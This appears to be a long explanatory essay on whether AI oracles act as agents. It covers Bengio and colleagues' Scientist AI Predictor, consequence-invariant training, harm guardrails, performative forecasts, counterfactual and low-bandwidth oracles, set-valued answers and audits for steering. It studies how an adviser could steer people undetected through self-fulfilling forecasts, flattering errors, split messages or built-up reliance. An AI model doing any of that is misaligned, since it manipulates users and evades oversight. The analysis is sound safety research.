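The new premise requires a system to have a model of the reader and to use it to select the output. A chatbot that tells a medical student how patients react to bad news needs a model of patients to answer correctly, but it isn't choosing its words for their effect on a patient. The premise also covers some harmless cases. A reading program that picks short words so that a child will understand them acts in this sense, because it selects its output for an effect on the reader.

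With the new premise, the argument no longer shows that every output is an action. Its supporters have to concede to Karnofsky that very capable software could produce only information without being an agent. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* described one candidate, a "Math Oracle" that receives a set of axioms, a statement to prove or disprove, a description of an idealised computer and its own source code. It returns to its initial state after every problem. It has no information about people, so it can't choose a proof for its effect on them, even if the proof greatly changes their work. Another commenter replied that such a system is of limited use until its builders add knowledge of physics, and potentially very dangerous once they add enough knowledge of the earth and people.

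They also give up a test that is easy to apply. An auditor can check that a system controls nothing but the pixels on a screen, as Byrnes wanted, but that check doesn't reveal whether the system used a model of the reader to choose those pixels. Chatbots learn from text that people wrote for other people to read, so if they don't choose outputs this way, the reason isn't that they know nothing about readers. The two flood programs might print the same warnings for years and differ only once the residents changed how they responded.

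## The case that influence is not agency unless outputs are chosen for their effects

If two programs can print the same warnings for years but for different reasons, an inspector has to look at how their developers built them. Yoshua Bengio's research group proposes to settle the matter through a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues outlined in 2025. In 2026 they wrote a formal safety argument for its central component, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. The argument is theoretical and includes no experiments.

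The 2025 proposal concedes to Yudkowsky's side that an oracle "may be viewed as an agent", because its users act on its answers. But it argues that removing any one of the three ingredients of agency (intelligence, the means to act and goals) would prevent most ways of losing control. The design limits the system's means to act and is meant to eliminate its goals.

On this account, having a goal means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Consider software that classifies photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous. It has no preference if its developers train it only to match how often each kind of mole occurs, but it does if they make one type of error count double. Doctors may have good reasons to count a missed cancer double, but Scientist AI would put that weighting in separate code that people can read.

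### Predicting an influence and using it

A commenter on the forum post announcing Bengio and colleagues' proposal complained that the proposal separates agents from other systems too sharply. The commenter argued that they could easily train a program to classify chess moves by quality, and that relabeling its classifications as "moves" would make the same program a chess-playing agent.

A defender can reply by changing the example slightly. Suppose a player consults the program during a game and always plays whichever move it lists second. A program that chose its lists to make her win would put the best move second, while one that only classifies moves would still put it first, even if it could predict her habit perfectly. Both programs could correctly predict what she will play after seeing the list, but only the first uses that prediction to choose the list.

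Another participant in the discussion defended oracles by arguing that their outputs depend on a criterion, such as truth, that stays the same whatever people do with the answer. The participant set aside self-fulfilling answers.

The two papers handle the Predictor's own influence differently. The 2025 proposal suggests asking about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the answer, for example because a computer deletes it immediately. The 2026 version also lets the Predictor forecast the effects of its answers. For example, users can ask how many skiers would stay home if the mountain service published a 30% avalanche risk, and the Predictor treats the publication as an event imposed from outside. If several answers would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by written criteria.

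### From a claim to an answer

In the first stage of the design, developers of a Scientist AI would rewrite the training data. Most text consists of people saying things, and a model that learns to continue such text may also learn to imitate the speakers' aims. The developers would therefore turn each source into a record that somebody made a claim, with the name, place and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, but whether the product is safe remains an open question. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

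Next, the developers train the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that somebody should hold after combining a starting opinion with all the evidence. In symbols, the target for an answer y in a context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the starting opinion and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records.

In an invented example, 70% of electric heaters are safe. Makers of safe heaters call them safe 99% of the time, and makers of unsafe ones do so 90% of the time. The company's statement therefore raises the probability that its heater is safe from 70% to only 72% (0.693 / 0.963). If an independent laboratory then finds no fault, which happens with 95% of safe heaters and 20% of unsafe ones, the probability rises to 92%. A model that only imitated manufacturers would have called the heater safe from the start.

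A second program, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question, such as "the thermostat fails when dusty". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and uses them to refine its answer. If somebody has claimed that the heater is safe, the Explainer must include "the heater is safe", so that the Predictor also estimates how likely that claim is to be true. Users can read the statements as an explanation. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because the Explainer selects statements by how much they improve the prediction, not by how they affect the reader. But the criterion for shortening a long chain of statements must still come from outside the Predictor.

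The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it could continue a plan that depended on what it told a user yesterday only if it could recover that plan from today's question.

### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals by ensuring that no signal depends on the effects of its deployed answers. Developers may penalise the Predictor for disagreeing with the posterior, but they may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of it because of effects that its answers had, are likely to have or ought to have. This rule also applies when they choose among versions saved during training.

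Training on user approval selects answers for their effect on the user. Suppose a woman asks whether her planned café will survive for three years, and the evidence suggests a 35% chance. Raters give that answer three stars and give "it has a great chance" five. Training then moves the model towards the five-star answer. Bengio and colleagues suspect that models acquire goals no developer specified through such training, together with imitation of human text. Under their rule, the developers would compare the model's 35% with the evidence about cafés and would not consider whether the answer disappointed the woman.

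The mathematical version of the rule is a symmetry condition requiring training to treat two futures alike if they are equally likely and differ only in ways the past leaves open. In the paper's example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the true chance of a step to the right, within limits of 25% and 75%. A forecaster could steer the counter to +10 by publishing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate.

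A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because left and right are otherwise alike and mirrored positions must get mirrored forecasts. If it publishes 75% at +5, it has to publish 25% at −5, which pushes the counter away from +10. The paper points out that the rule still permits pulling the counter back to 0 from both sides, since that treats left and right alike. The rule is also hard to check from a system's answers, so an inspector would need access to the training code and the records of how the developers chose the final version.

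### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, separate code asks the Predictor two questions. How likely is a specified harm H if the system releases the answer, and how likely is it if the system stays silent? The code compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | silence) ≥ α.

Q is the Predictor's estimate and α is a threshold that people set in advance.

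Suppose α is 0.5. If releasing an answer raises the chance of a poisoning from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70 and the system withholds it. If another answer raises the chance of a harm from 50% to 51%, the log-odds rise by only 0.04 and the system releases it. Both answers add one percentage point of risk, so the rule is much stricter about rare harms than common ones.

Code that withholds an answer because of what people would do with it selects outputs for their effects. By this section's standard, the complete system therefore has some agency, even if the Predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any agency to be in code that auditors can read and that follows written criteria. In a software example from Lu and Bengio, another program proposes installing a security patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service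 or open a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares those estimates with limits that people have set.

The assumption behind the rule, that silence is the cautious choice, is reasonable when someone asks how to culture a pathogen, but not when a town's residents ask whether their river will flood.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior exactly, but real training stops short of that, and some imperfect Predictors might be dangerous. The 2026 paper counts a Predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, running it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount over a system that never answered. Its main theorem is

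Pr(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Untrained Predictors, whose parameters are random, can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are, overall, from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any one band. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three bands, that the dangerous shares before training are 1, 2 and 5 in a million, and that training multiplies the share in any band by at most 20. R_shell is the largest of these shares, 5 in a million, and C_bad is 20. The chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor is then at most 20 × 5 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, because the dangerous share in whatever band training ends in is at most 20 times its starting value, and no starting share exceeded 5 in a million.

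The algebra is therefore safe, and everything depends on how small the two factors are. If C_bad were 200,000 in this example, the bound would be 1, which is true of every probability. The paper says that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Its wider safety argument relies on conditions with different kinds of support:

- It assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and argues that C_bad is likely to be small. Training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.
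- It argues, but doesn't prove for any specific danger, that R_shell is small. The harms it has in mind require many errors that all serve the same plan, and few random Predictors would make exactly those errors.
- It assumes that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. If this is false, training that succeeds perfectly will yield a dangerous Predictor.

That last assumption can fail even when every answer passes the guardrail. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, and the increases add up. Ten such answers would raise the chance of the harm from 1% to about 36%.

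To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. A plan to harm 100 healthy users might need the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

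That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A Predictor that mistook talk of starving oneself for ordinary dieting might misjudge thousands of messages for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors had this misconception and it was enough to cause every error, the dangerous share would be 1 in 100. An appendix to the paper acknowledges the problem in geometric terms, noting that harmful errors are less rare if they lie in directions that many Predictors share.

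It is also unclear whether randomness is a reassuring starting point. In the 2025 forum discussion, a commenter arguing about computing costs imagined drawing a network's parameters at random until the network predicted well, and remarked that people probably don't consider this safer than ordinary training. R_shell concerns networks of this kind. The paper suggests searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

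### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the first stage, which turns sources into records of claims, but they don't provide an algorithm for it, and some cases look difficult. If a nurse types a temperature into a patient's file, the entry could be a measurement or a claim by the nurse. Under the requirements, doubtful cases count as claims, which is cautious but leaves the Predictor with fewer facts to learn from.

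The safety argument covers only harm that comes from goals hidden in the Predictor. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who use accurate answers to do harm, and agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The 2025 proposal had already warned that somebody could use the system to design a biological weapon or to write propaganda for particular groups of voters. It proposes screening questions and answers with a second copy of the system, but says that technical measures also need to be backed by laws and treaties.

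Even the word "dangerous" in the theorem refers to what the posterior would predict from the available records, not to what would really happen. If no record mentions that two common cleaning products react to form a poisonous gas, an ideal Predictor may predict no harm from recommending both.

Finally, the Predictor might hold information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of getting it out "eliciting latent knowledge". The design helps by making the system state its reasons as sentences and penalising it when the probabilities it gives them are inconsistent. According to the paper, this is a partial solution, because a neural network may represent things that it can't put into sentences.

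Given these limits, Lu and Bengio claim too much when they write that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence. Consequence-invariant training does remove the reward for doing so, but the bound concerns whether a trained network could still end up manipulating people by accident, and it depends on two unknown numbers.

### Whether a useful adviser can ignore its users' reactions

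A company that sells advice will want to know whether the advice worked. The design lets the company use what it learns, but only for the next version. If a gardener reports that her tomatoes died after she followed an app's watering advice, the company can add the report to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. The report is then evidence about tomatoes and about what gardeners report. The company must not use it as a score that pushes the model towards answers gardeners like.

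Bengio and colleagues also expect critics to say that competitive systems have to search, run experiments and use tools. They reply that surrounding code or people can do these things and give the results to the Predictor as further context. For any learned component that selects a tool, success should mean a better prediction, not a better outcome in the world. This seems workable for forecasting, engineering estimates and much of science, where customers pay for accuracy.

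Customers' reactions are harder to keep out of the decision about which version to sell. Suppose a company trains ten Predictors from different random starting points. All ten are equally accurate on the fixed data but make different small errors. If the company tries each on a thousand subscribers and keeps the one with the most renewals, it has selected a Predictor for its effects on people, although each training run followed the rule. Consequence-invariance forbids this too, so the company would have to choose blindly or use only tests on the fixed data. Even if twenty companies all obey the rule, customers can still choose among them, and the companies whose Predictors make errors that happen to flatter people may be the ones that survive.

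Commercial pressure can also affect the code around a Predictor. A weather company with an honest Predictor may display a 5% chance of rain as 20%, because customers mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need. The Predictor is still disinterested, but the displayed number was chosen for its effect. An auditor could find the line of code that changed the number, which would be much harder if the same bias were spread through a neural network's parameters.

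Giving up feedback may also reduce performance. One participant in the forum discussion ranked training methods by how likely they are to produce an agent, from most likely, a system trained for years on a company's share price, to least likely, one whose training score depends directly on its outputs. Another participant agreed that the second kind would probably be less agentic for the same amount of computing. But if it also learned less, developers who needed a given level of ability would use more computing power, which might restore some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion had measured the net effect.

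### Whether a disinterested answer is safer when people obey it

One commenter on the announcement wrote that the system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. The participant who had defended oracles thought this went too far, since following an answer doesn't change how the system selected it. Another replied that a random link between answers and actions would probably be fine, but that many people will use an oracle in very direct ways, for instance by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing it. This raises the question of whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world towards an outcome when people use it like this.

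If a warehouse owner asks an oracle which program would make a robot move the most boxes per hour, the true answer may be a program that never slows down for people. The oracle didn't choose that answer in order to move boxes. The goal came from the owner's question, and the robot would carry it out. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking their system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even though nobody rewarded it for reaching goals.

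An ordinary mistake does the same damage whether or not the system that made it chooses its outputs for their effects. If software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse gives it, the overdose is equally dangerous in either case.

Whether outputs are chosen for their effects matters when someone checks them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's software recommends 10,000 doses and gets 100 wrong. If its recommendations aren't chosen for their effect on the pharmacist, its mistakes don't tend to be ones she would miss, and she catches 80. A second program also gets 100 wrong, but its developers rewarded it whenever a pharmacist accepted a dose. Its mistakes tend to look right, so she catches only 20, and 80 wrong doses get through instead of 20. If she stops checking and approves everything, all 100 get through with either program.

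Disinterest can still matter when people follow a long series of answers. If a hospital follows every purchasing recommendation, a disinterested adviser's errors will usually be spread over many suppliers, whereas an adviser trained to raise one supplier's sales will gradually send that supplier all the business. A shared misconception can also skew a thousand honest answers in the same direction, and a hospital that has stopped checking would have trouble distinguishing this from trained bias. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one of several layers of protection, alongside independent verification, limits on what software may access, and human approval for some actions.

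## Who chooses when several answers are acceptable

When a hospital asks an AI adviser to name a supplier, several suppliers are often equally good, and the adviser has to pick one even if it has no interest in which the hospital uses. Honesty rules out the bad suppliers but doesn't determine which of the good ones the adviser names. That choice may depend on a habit left over from training, a random number or a preference. If it depends on a preference, the adviser can steer the hospital without ever giving a wrong answer.

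### Counting the room to steer

Much the same thing happens when an adviser can't mention everything that is true. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city. The assistant knows ten relevant facts and has space for four. It could choose 210 sets and put each in 24 orders, which makes 5,040 answers, all of them true. Most would be poor advice because they leave out the salary or the night shifts. If one in ten is acceptable, 504 remain. Some open with the salary and others with the distance from her parents, and her decision might depend on which one she reads.

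Bits measure how much room the system has to steer. One bit is a choice between two options, and N equally good answers give log₂ N bits. Eight equally good answers give three bits, and the nurse's 504 give about nine. The bits from separate questions add up because the numbers of good answers multiply. Two questions with eight equally good answers each allow 64 combinations, or six bits. Ten such questions give 30 bits, enough to pick one sequence of answers out of about a billion, and a hundred give 300.

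The number of bits limits how finely an adviser can select among futures, but it doesn't measure how much the selection matters. Choosing among eight identical brands of paper clip takes three bits and gives the adviser no influence, while a one-bit choice between two equally qualified candidates may determine who becomes a judge. Even many bits add up to little steering unless the choices serve a common aim.

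A fixed rule such as alphabetical order would take the choice away from the adviser, although it would be unfair to firms late in the alphabet. The adviser might still decide which firms count as tied.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen without manipulation, for instance when drivers crowd onto a recommended route. Sometimes the change is welcome. Doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes. The same survey warns that firms with enough of this power can steer populations towards more profitable outcomes for themselves.

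Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a simple case with invented companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit is 0.7 times its baseline, meaning what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 0.6 times the prediction. A company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6 earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8,

so the forecast was right about a world without forecasts and wrong about this one. A self-consistent answer is a prediction that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. Here it has to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. This company has only one such answer, so consistency leaves the forecaster nothing to choose.

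Other questions have no self-consistent answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds 50%. In the paper's simplified model, the outbreak happens if and only if there is no distancing. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak and a forecast of 50% or less lets it happen, so no forecast matches the actual chance of an outbreak. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of few cases with distancing and one of many cases without it. Both stay correct whatever the government decides, provided that the forecasts affect the outbreak only through that decision.

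Conditional forecasts bring back a motive to steer if the forecaster is rewarded for accuracy. Suppose one policy has a predictable result and another has an unpredictable one. A forecaster who is rewarded more for confident, correct forecasts would like the government to choose the predictable policy. The forecaster can make the other policy look bad without penalty, because nobody tests a forecast about a policy the government rejects. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in this setting, and they derive special rules that work under further conditions.

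A question can also have several self-consistent answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 10%, the chance becomes 10%. The same is true of 90% and 80%, but 80% is unstable because a slightly different announcement would send the chance towards 10% or 90%. Any of the three answers would be honest. Heitzig argues that an oracle that picks one is making a decision about the founder's world on grounds that are not in her question.

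Choosing among three answers gives only about 1.6 bits. The drifting counter that Bengio and colleagues use to illustrate consequence-invariant training gives more, because every forecast from 25% to 75% comes true. In whole percentages, that is 51 answers to choose from, or 5.7 bits at every step.

### Why rewarding accuracy does not settle the choice

One might expect a reward for accuracy to produce an honest forecast and leave the choice among honest forecasts to chance. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that it does neither. In their example, a newspaper publishes a forecast p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

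f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper pays its forecaster by the quadratic rule, a standard scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy when forecasts have no influence. The score is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, minus p² + (1 − p)². On average, the honest answers of 10% and 90% each score 0.82, and 60% scores 0.52. But announcing that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely and scores 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892. The best-paid forecast is therefore slightly dishonest and nearly guarantees the run, although the bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

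Oesterheld and colleagues show that such distortion is typical. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is bounded, but the forecaster still prefers the highest or lowest of the self-consistent answers. No rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

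They also describe training methods that don't reward the choice. The trainer adjusts the forecast towards the observed outcome, treating that outcome as fixed, then publishes the new forecast, observes the new outcome and repeats. For the company, this produces forecasts of 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, approaching 10.5. For the bank, a forecast that starts at 50% falls to 10%, while one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. The process never compares the two endpoints, but whoever sets the starting forecast chooses between them, perhaps without knowing it.

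### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when its answer has no readers. On a small random share of questions, an "erasure" takes place. A computer hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets zero, its operators switch it off, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

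R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by stating the average value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. A message that tricks people into releasing the oracle earns it nothing, since they can only read the message when the reward is already zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 companies whose baseline profits ran from 0 to 25. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. It would learn to predict a profit of 25 for the most profitable company, which would then earn 32.5 once investors had read the forecast.

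Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the counterfactual answer is no longer in the world it describes. The objection is strong in the founder's case, because she wants to know what will happen now that her investors have seen the forecast. It hardly matters for an earthquake, which no forecast can cause or prevent. A newspaper might even prefer the counterfactual answer about the bank, because it describes what would happen if the paper printed nothing.

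The oracle also learns slowly under this design. If 1% of answers are erased, the operators need to ask about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples, and they don't see the answers to those 1,000. If they put an erased question to a second oracle and read its reply, the first oracle can anticipate this, and its answer will describe a world with a published forecast. A computer must also be able to check the outcome of each question in a way that can't be manipulated. For example, the operators can ask whether a treatment works only if doctors are willing to test it whenever the answer is erased.

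### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". A list of 32 answers limits the oracle to five bits of information per question, however capable it is. Its reward must also be episodic, meaning it depends only on the current question. An oracle that optimized for later rewards might give answers that were each harmless but dangerous together.

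Suppose the list names companies and the question is which company's share price will do best this week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving the oracle a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the final rank of the company it named. With five companies, naming the winner earns 1 and naming the runner-up earns 0.75.

But people read this oracle's answer before the week is over, so its reward depends partly on the answer's own effects. Suppose that without a forecast, a brewery's shares would rise 3% and a bakery's 2%. If being named adds half a point, naming the bakery lifts its rise only to 2.5%, so the brewery is still the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving", because the best answer is the same as if the oracle had stayed silent. If being named adds five points, the firm the oracle names will rise the most, whether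 that is the bakery with 7% or the brewery with 8%. Both answers are then correct, and the oracle decides which firm's shareholders gain more. A short list of answers doesn't prevent this, so people have to recognise and avoid questions where more than one answer would make itself true.

Short lists also tempt users to combine answers. To choose among 1,024 options when only five-bit messages seem safe, they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. Users can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first half before they start the second oracle, but many questions don't divide into parts that can be checked separately.

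Some questions need human judgement. For instance, the oracle could recommend one of several research projects. Its users could fund that project and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better they thought its choice had done. The oracle's answers are then selected for their effect on the people who judge them, which gives it a motive to influence those people. Restricting the oracle to a list of projects limits how much it can do with this motive but doesn't remove it.

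### Letting outside code choose

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the code around the Predictor makes the choice. It keeps a candidate forecast q if the Predictor would still give that estimate once the system had published q:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate for event y in context x, and "do" marks publication as imposed from outside. In the bank example the code would keep 10%, 60% and 90%. It then has to apply its written criteria. These may include how well the system performs on fixed test data, how closely q satisfies the equation, and which candidate carries the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm. If the harm is a bank run, the code publishes 10%.

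This is probably the most practical remedy, since it produces one usable number and a written record of why the system chose it. But it moves the choice to whoever writes the criteria. In the founder's example, a rule that minimises business failures favours 90%, while one that minimises investors' losses might favour 10%, because investors would then invest little.

The order of the criteria can matter as much as their content. When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the code to publish one that comes close. In the Covid example, a forecast of 50% leads to no distancing and a certain outbreak, so it is wrong by 50 points. A forecast of 51% prevents the outbreak, so it is wrong by 51 points. Code that minimizes error first therefore publishes 50% and the outbreak happens, while code that minimizes harm first publishes a higher forecast and prevents it. An auditor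 who read only the list of criteria could easily miss the effect of their order, because each criterion sounds reasonable.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig tries to remove any choice between answers once the rule is fixed. A mathematical rule determines which set of probabilities the oracle reports. Let f(C) be the predicted chance of success if the oracle answers with the set C. The empty set ∅ means that the oracle refuses to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

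One might ask only that f(C) be a member of C, so that the outcome lies within the announced set. This is too weak. The set containing only 10% passes and so does the set containing only 90%, so somebody would still have to choose between them. "Anything from 0% to 100%" always passes too. Heitzig therefore adds that a reader who hears a set may settle on any part of it, and that the answer should hold up whichever part that is. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

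C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Several sets may satisfy this equation, and the oracle reports the smallest, called the least fixed point of the operation on the right-hand side. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because enlarging C can add possible reactions but never remove any. To find it, the oracle starts with only the baseline and adds the reactions to every set it can form from the values collected so far. It repeats this step until nothing new appears, although it may only approach the answer in the limit.

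If the answer must be an interval, it often runs from the baseline to the value that repeated forecasting would reach. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, and announcing a range never produces an outcome beyond those its individual values would produce. For the company with a baseline of 6, the oracle would answer "between 6 and 10.5", where 6 is the outcome if it stays silent and 10.5 is the forecast that comes true.

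The founder's case is harder. In Heitzig's worked version, the founder's baseline is 40%, and ambiguous answers unsettle her, which pulls the outcome back towards 40%. The smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26% and scattered values up to 40%. It omits 80% and 90%, although both would come true if announced, because repeated forecasts that start at 40% fall towards 10%. Forecasts that started above 80% would rise to 90%. The rule does not favour success or failure, but its result depends heavily on the baseline.

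Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-consistent number. For the founder it gives 10% to 90%, which treats her possible futures evenly but tells her little. He calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision", so the designer still has some discretion even if the oracle has none. The method also needs estimates of how people would react to many answers that the oracle never gives, and only the published answer is tested against events. It also doesn't help the nurse, whose adviser had to select facts rather than a number.

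### How to tell whether a system uses the room

An auditor can use ties to check whether an adviser favors some acceptable answers over others. Accuracy records are little help here, because every answer in question is acceptable. If eight suppliers are equally good and an adviser picks at random, each should get about 12 or 13 of 100 orders. An adviser that names the same firm 60 times is not choosing at random, but the reason may simply be that the firm's name is common in the training data.

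To find out, the auditor can change the consequences of the choice while keeping the suppliers equally good. For example, the auditor could tell the system that another of the eight firms will now pay for the system's next upgrade. If the system is choosing out of habit, its orders will stay where they were. If the orders move to that firm, and move again when the auditor names a third, the system is choosing suppliers for the consequences. Kenton and colleagues applied this test to the mouse and the cheese.

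Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to test, because an auditor can't easily rearrange a whole market. Bengio and colleagues suggest detecting aiming statistically, by checking whether a system reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. If the system in their example always forecasts 50%, the counter has about a 7% chance of being within two steps of +10 after 1,000 steps. If it uses forecasts of 75% and 25% to steer towards +10, the chance is about 96%. Ten runs in a row ending there would be overwhelming evidence of steering, even though every forecast came true.

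The auditor has to name the suspected target before looking at the record, because almost any long record contains some coincidence that seems meaningful afterwards. The signature also depends on repetition. If a system used its freedom to choose between answers only once, publishing a 90% chance of a run on a bank when 10% would have been equally honest, the auditor would see only a bank run that the system had correctly predicted.

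## Measuring how far an adviser can steer outcomes

If a system correctly predicts one bank run, an auditor can't tell from that case alone whether the system steered towards it. It may be easier to ask how far an adviser could steer people if it tried. The length of its messages is easy to count but is a poor measure of this. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists restricting an oracle to "yes" and "no" among the possible safety measures, but an early-warning system's one-bit answer to whether enemy missiles are on their way can settle whether a war starts. A 300-page report on the enemy's forces takes up several million bits and has no effect if nobody reads it.

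A measure of how far an adviser steers outcomes needs a baseline, which is what people would have done without the adviser. A navigation app that recommends the road a driver already takes every morning hasn't changed her route, even if she always follows it. The measure also has to account for how often people follow the advice, since a plan that everyone ignores has no effect. Finally, it has to specify a time period, because effects can accumulate. A savings app that persuades a customer to put £10 a week into a fund has redirected £10 after one week and £5,200 after ten years.

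Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds all three into a mathematical model of one person and one adviser. The paper consists of proofs and worked examples, with no experiments.

### A person who follows some of the advice

In each round of the model, the adviser sends a message m and the person then does something that moves the world from situation x to a new one:

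xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) · T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ · D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

T₀ gives the probabilities of what happens next if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives the probabilities if they follow the adviser's message. The weight ε, called the influence coefficient, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the adviser's messages. At 0 the person ignores the adviser, and at 1 the adviser acts through the person as directly as if it had an actuator. Suppose a driver would always take the motorway without advice, and an app directs her to the ring road. If ε is 0.3, she takes the ring road 30% of the time.

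The influence coefficient also changes from round to round, and the adviser's own messages change it:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, while a plain answer may have an η of 0. The factor 1 − ε means that reliance grows more slowly as less independence remains. If reliance ε is 0.5, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the next value of ε is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.525. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or about 67%. If reliance never fades (δ = 0), it approaches 100%.

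Oberman illustrates this with a person who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking. A year later they follow every turn it gives and couldn't find the route alone, although they still want to go to the same places. Oberman calls the equation a caricature and says he chose it because it is simple enough to support proofs.

### The adviser's power and the person's power

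Oberman defines the adviser's power as the largest deviation it could cause from the person's default course:

Dev(x, ε) = max over message plans σ of TV(f with σ, f without the adviser)

The term f records how much time the process spends in each situation and what the person does there, with later rounds counting for less. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. For a single trip, the app can raise the probability that the person takes the ring road from 0 to 30%, so the deviation is 0.3. In general, the largest deviation the adviser can cause in one round is ε times what it could cause if the person always obeyed.

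The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over the person's plans π of min over message plans σ of V(π, σ)

V is the total value of the outcomes, by the person's own standards. The value a person can guarantee is the V they get if they choose the best plan for the occasions when they don't follow the advice, and the messages are then the worst possible. Suppose a student gets a homework problem every evening. Solving it herself is worth 1 to her, copying a solution is worth 0, and left alone she always solves it. If she follows 30% of an app's messages, she can guarantee only 0.7 an evening on average, because the app could tell her to copy every time.

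An app that always told the student to solve the problem herself would leave her with the full value of 1, but her guarantee would still be 0.7. Oberman chooses this worst-case standard deliberately and compares it to the republican idea of freedom, under which a servant with a kind master is still unfree. The stricter standard makes sense for a safety guarantee because a company could change the app's messages in the next update. However, a reader who cares only about what happens to the student may think the definition counts a loss where there is none.

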